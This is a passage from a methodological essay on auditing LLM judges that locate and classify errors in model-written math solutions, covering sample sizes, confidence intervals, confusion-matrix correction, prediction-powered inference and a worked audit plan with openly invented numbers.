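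Han and colleagues had experts review every label, which would take about 327 hours at one minute per label. They don't report how many labels the experts changed, so readers can't tell how careful the review was, although it sounds like the most thorough of the five checks. They report that two judges agreed on 1,110 of 1,111 verdicts about whether one model's final answers were correct, but deciding that is far easier than choosing a cause.

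The causes were also hard to assign because the labelling models received only the text of the question, the reference solution and the response. The most common cause was imprecise reading of an image, with a median share of 33.4% across the 28 solvers. Without the image, a misread graph may be hard to distinguish from a correct reading followed by a bad inference.

Li and colleagues used gpt-6.1-sol, a model from the same developer as GPT-6 Astra, as the auditor. LLM judges often make the same mistakes, so its approval is weaker evidence than a person's would be.

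### Which solutions the auditors saw

An audit's findings apply to the pool that was sampled. Theron sampled 15 solutions by a Qwen model and 15 by a Llama model, all with wrong answers, but audited none of the 827 errors (41% of 2,017) from the other two solvers, Mistral-7B and Phi-4. The test on 200 ProcessBench items partly fills this gap because it used similar grade-school and competition problems and included correct solutions, but its solutions came from other models.

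The weak point remains the 231 solutions with right answers in which the judge reported an error. The judge passed another 1,821 solutions with right answers. At its ProcessBench rate of 3 false alarms in 100 correct solutions, it would have raised about 56 here, so roughly a quarter of the 231 reported errors would be false. Because ProcessBench tested it on only 100 correct solutions, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 1% to 8.5%, which gives between about 20 and 170 false alarms. Theron appropriately repeated part of the analysis without these 231 solutions and reached the same conclusion.

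Li and colleagues stratified their audit by solver and benchmark, sampling 12 errors from each of the four combinations. The auditor confirmed 11 of 12 in each of three groups and 9 of 12 in the fourth. The overall rate is 87.5%, or 90.15% when each group is weighted by its size. The weighted rate is higher because the group with the lowest rate contains only 290 of the 3,197 errors. Equal samples are useful for comparing groups, but 12 errors per group are too few to do so reliably, since the 95% interval for 9 of 12 runs from 47% to 91%.

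Kohler and colleagues describe their audit as targeted, so its rates may not hold for the whole pool. The reviewers confirmed 92% of the discrepancies but only 67% of the 49 labels for the source of a discrepancy. They rejected 6 of these labels and were unsure about 10, so between 67% and 88% were right, depending on the unsure cases.

This matters for one of the study's main findings, that most discrepancies come from vague descriptions in the papers and fewer from the agents. The reviewers could usually see that two pieces of code differed, but often couldn't tell what had caused the difference. Using a Claude model to assign the sources also changed the share attributed to agents. Kohler and colleagues call the shares indicative, which seems right.

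### Missed errors and earlier errors

Suppose a solution has a false statement in step 3 and an unrelated slip in step 7, and the judge reports step 7 as the first faulty step. An auditor who checks only step 7 will confirm that it is wrong. The auditor would have to check the earlier steps to find the error in step 3.

Confirming reported errors measures precision but not recall, because the auditor never sees the errors that the judge missed. If a judge reports a real error in 90 of 100 solutions, but 30 of those 90 contain an earlier error, its confirmation rate is 90% and its exact localisation accuracy is 60%.

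Li and colleagues prompted GPT-6 Astra to mark every uncorrected error, including separate downstream ones, rather than only the first. The solvers failed 715 times and the judge marked 3,197 errors, or about 4.5 per failure. At most 715 of these errors (22%) can be the first in their solution. The confirmation rate suits their purpose, which was to repair errors one at a time, but it does not measure accuracy in finding the first faulty step.

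An auditor who sees the judge's label can test the reported location by checking whether that step is wrong and whether every earlier step is sound. Checking the earlier steps takes nearly as long as labelling the solution from scratch, so there is little reason to show the auditor the judge's label.

### How many labels to check

Small audits leave wide confidence intervals. Theron's 28 matches out of 30 give a 95% interval of 79–98%, and one match fewer would give about 74–97%. The ProcessBench result, 85 of 100, gives about 77–91%. (These are Wilson intervals, which work well for small samples.) A check of 30 solutions can rule out a judge that is wrong half the time, but it can't distinguish an excellent judge from one that gets one location in five wrong.

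Perfect agreement on a small number of diagnoses is only weak evidence that they are reliable. The reviewer for Wu and colleagues endorsed all 12 diagnoses for one question type, but the confidence interval for the agreement rate still extends down to 76%.

If the true rate is about p, estimating it to within d takes roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

labels. For a rate near 80%, that is 62 labels for a margin of 10 percentage points, 246 for 5 points and 683 for 3 points. The size of the pool hardly matters until the sample is a large part of it. But each rate that the researchers want to report separately, for each solver or error type, needs its own sample.

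How accurate a study's labels need to be depends on its conclusion. Theron found that the solvers' average stated confidence at the first faulty step was between 95.1% and 99.9%, depending on the model. Because a label could be off by one step, Theron also checked the steps on either side. For the Qwen model, the averages across the three steps were 94.8%, 95.1% and 95.0%. Labels that are off by one step therefore can't be why no drop in confidence appeared, and the finding would hold even with a considerably less accurate judge. A claim that 40% of a model's errors are conceptual needs more accurate labels, because every wrong label changes the count.

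### How a judge's mistakes distort shares

Take a judge that labels 90% of conceptual errors as conceptual, but also 40% of execution errors. If p is the true share of conceptual errors, the share it reports is

q = 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p)

When the judge reports 60%, the true share is

p = (0.6 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4) = 40%

Most errors are then execution errors, although the judge labelled most of them conceptual. This judge would report 40% conceptual errors for a solver that made none, and could never report more than 90%. It would also shrink the difference between two solvers with true shares of 20% and 60%, reporting 50% and 70%.

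Raw counts of error types don't show how often the judge mislabelled an error. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, used one judge, DeepSeek-V4, to find the root cause of wrong answers on a set of competition problems. They report that a large fraction came from failing to understand what to solve, rather than from calculation errors, and use this to motivate a new training method. The method may work well for other reasons, but a judge that tends to read slips as misunderstandings would produce the same counts, so they should be reported with the judge's error rates.

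With three or more types, the two rates become a confusion matrix M. Its entry Mᵢⱼ is the probability that the judge assigns label i to an error of true type j. If p lists the true shares and q the reported ones, then

q = Mp, and so p = M⁻¹q

Here is an invented matrix, in which each column adds up to 100%:

| Judge's label | True conceptual | True method | True execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 80% | 50% | 20% |
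| Method | 10% | 40% | 0% |
| Execution | 10% | 10% | 80% |

If the true shares are 20% conceptual, 20% method and 60% execution, the judge's labels give 38%, 10% and 52%. Inverting the matrix recovers the true shares exactly if the matrix is exact.

In practice it comes from an audit. Suppose the audit contained ten method errors, of which the judge recognised four, called five conceptual and called one an execution error. Now suppose it had recognised only three or two, and called the rest of those cases conceptual:

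| Method errors recognised | Corrected conceptual | Corrected method | Corrected execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 3 of 10 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 2 of 10 | −20% | 60% | 60% |

Changing one audited label halves the estimated share of conceptual errors, and changing two makes it negative. Researchers can keep the estimates between 0% and 100%, but that only hides the lack of data. The correction needs a reasonable number of audited errors of every type, including rare ones.

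### Prediction-powered inference

When the audited solutions are a random sample of the ones in the study, there is a safer method. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023 as a way to combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels. For a category share, the simplest version is

estimate = judge's share of all solutions + (experts' share − judge's share) in the audit

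Suppose the judge from the first example labels 6,000 of 10,000 errors conceptual. Experts then label a random 200 of the 10,000. The judge labelled 120 of these conceptual, and the experts label 80 so. The corrected estimate of the conceptual share is 60% + (40% − 60%) = 40%. Because the 200 are chosen at random, this correction removes the judge's bias on average, however large it is.

An inaccurate judge still makes the estimate less precise. This judge disagrees with the experts on 56 of the 200 items they labelled, and the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, the same as from the experts' 200 labels alone. If the judge mislabelled only 5% of each type, the margin would be about 3 points. Experts working without a judge would need about 960 labels to match that.

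A refinement gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative. With category labels, this amounts to asking what the experts found within each of the judge's categories. In the example, 72 of the 120 errors labelled conceptual really are (60%), and so are 8 of the 80 labelled execution (10%). Weighting these by the judge's totals gives

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%

with a margin of about 6 points. Inverting the confusion matrix from the same 200 labels gives a margin of about 12, because it divides by the difference between 0.9 and 0.4 and so doubles every sampling error.

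A confusion matrix from an audit of another collection, such as a benchmark, can still be used for a different mixture of errors if the judge labels each type of error in the same way in both collections. The share of errors in each of the judge's categories that truly belong there changes with the mixture. If only 10% of the errors were conceptual, 20% of those that this judge labelled conceptual would really be so, instead of 60%.

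### When correction fails

Researchers often audit one model's solutions and apply the resulting correction to several models. Suppose 40% of the errors made by each of two solvers are conceptual, and the judge labels 90% of those correctly for both. The second solver writes more tersely, and the judge mislabels 55% of its execution errors as conceptual, compared with 40% for the first. The judge therefore labels 69% of the second solver's errors conceptual. Correcting that figure with the first solver's rates gives 58%, so the researchers would report an 18-point difference between solvers that have the same share of conceptual errors. A larger audit of the first solver would not fix this.

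Labelling error rates can also differ between groups that a study creates. Li and colleagues turned each marked error into a short separate question, which the solver answered four times. The solver was right at most twice on 497 of the 3,197 questions (15.55%), and they treat those errors as reproducible weaknesses and most of the others as passing slips. A model wrote each question and its reference answer using GPT-6 Astra's account of the error. If that account was wrong, the reference answer may be wrong too, and a solver that had been right all along would repeatedly be marked wrong.

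The weighted audit rate implies that about 315 of the marked errors are not genuine. If these are spread evenly across the marked errors, they barely affect the 15.55% figure, but if they are concentrated among the 497 reproducible errors, they could make up more than half of that group. The question writer was instructed to cross-check each account, which should prevent some of this concentration. The audit can't show how much remains, because its sample of 48 probably included only about seven reproducible errors.

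Correction also moves the counts towards the experts' labels, which may be wrong. If two experts often choose different types, a precise estimate of one expert's labels would give a false sense of certainty. None of these formulas can correct for the bias in an audit where reviewers saw the judge's labels when approving them, because any deference to the judge makes its error rates look smaller and the correction too small.

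### An audit plan for 1,000 wrong solutions

Suppose a solver has given 1,000 wrong answers to competition problems, and researchers want to identify the first faulty step and the error type in each. The numbers in this plan are invented.

1. Before any labelling, the researchers check the answer keys and write down the rules. The rules state whether a repaired error counts, which type takes priority when two fit, and when to answer "no error" or "can't tell". The researchers also decide how precise the result must be, here about 5 percentage points for the common types.

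2. The judge labels all 1,000 solutions. A program rejects impossible labels, which do occur: in three of Theron's solutions, the judge named a step beyond the end of the solution. The judge reports 520 conceptual errors, 60 method errors, 380 execution errors and 40 solutions without an error.

3. The researchers draw a random sample within each of the judge's categories. They take 100 conceptual, 40 method and 80 execution labels, and all 40 solutions in which the judge found nothing. A simple random sample of the same size would contain only about 16 of the method labels and 10 of the "no error" ones.

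4. Experts receive the problem, the checked reference and the numbered solution in random order, without the judge's labels. They name the first faulty step and its type. A second expert independently labels 60 of the 260 solutions, chosen at random, to measure how well experts agree. At 20 minutes per solution the first round takes about 87 hours. At the 90 minutes that Hard2Verify's annotators needed for an olympiad solution, it would take 390.

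5. Where an expert and the judge differ, another expert sees both labels in random order, with no indication of which is the judge's, and chooses one or neither. The researchers keep the original blind labels and report agreement from those.

After this last step, the experts' labels are as follows:

| Judge's label | Solutions | Audited | Conceptual | Method | Execution | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
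| Conceptual | 520 | 100 | 62 | 10 | 26 | 2 |
| Method | 60 | 40 | 8 | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| Execution | 380 | 80 | 8 | 4 | 66 | 2 |
| No error | 40 | 40 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 20 |

The estimated number of conceptual errors is

520 × 0.62 + 60 × 0.20 + 380 × 0.10 + 6 ≈ 378

The same calculation for each type gives these shares:

| Type | Judge's share | Corrected share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 52% | 38% | 33–43% |
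| Method | 6% | 12% | 9–15% |
| Execution | 38% | 46% | 42–51% |

Execution errors are the most common type, and method errors are about twice as frequent as in the judge's counts. The experts found no error in another 4% of the solutions, so the researchers should recheck those answer keys.

Location accuracy should be weighted the same way. Suppose the experts name the judge's step in 72 of the 100 conceptual cases, 26 of the 40 method cases and 64 of the 80 execution cases, and agree that 20 of the remaining 40 solutions have no error. The raw rate is 182 of 260, or 70%, while the rate weighted by category size is 74%. The researchers should also report how often the experts found an earlier error than the judge did, since a confirmation check would have missed those cases.

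If the 1,000 solutions came equally from two solvers, the researchers would have to draw a separate audit sample for each solver and correct each solver's counts separately. With the same total of 260 audited solutions, the margin for each solver's conceptual share would grow to about 7 points, and the margin for the difference between the two shares would grow to about 10. To claim a smaller difference, the researchers would need to audit more solutions from both solvers.
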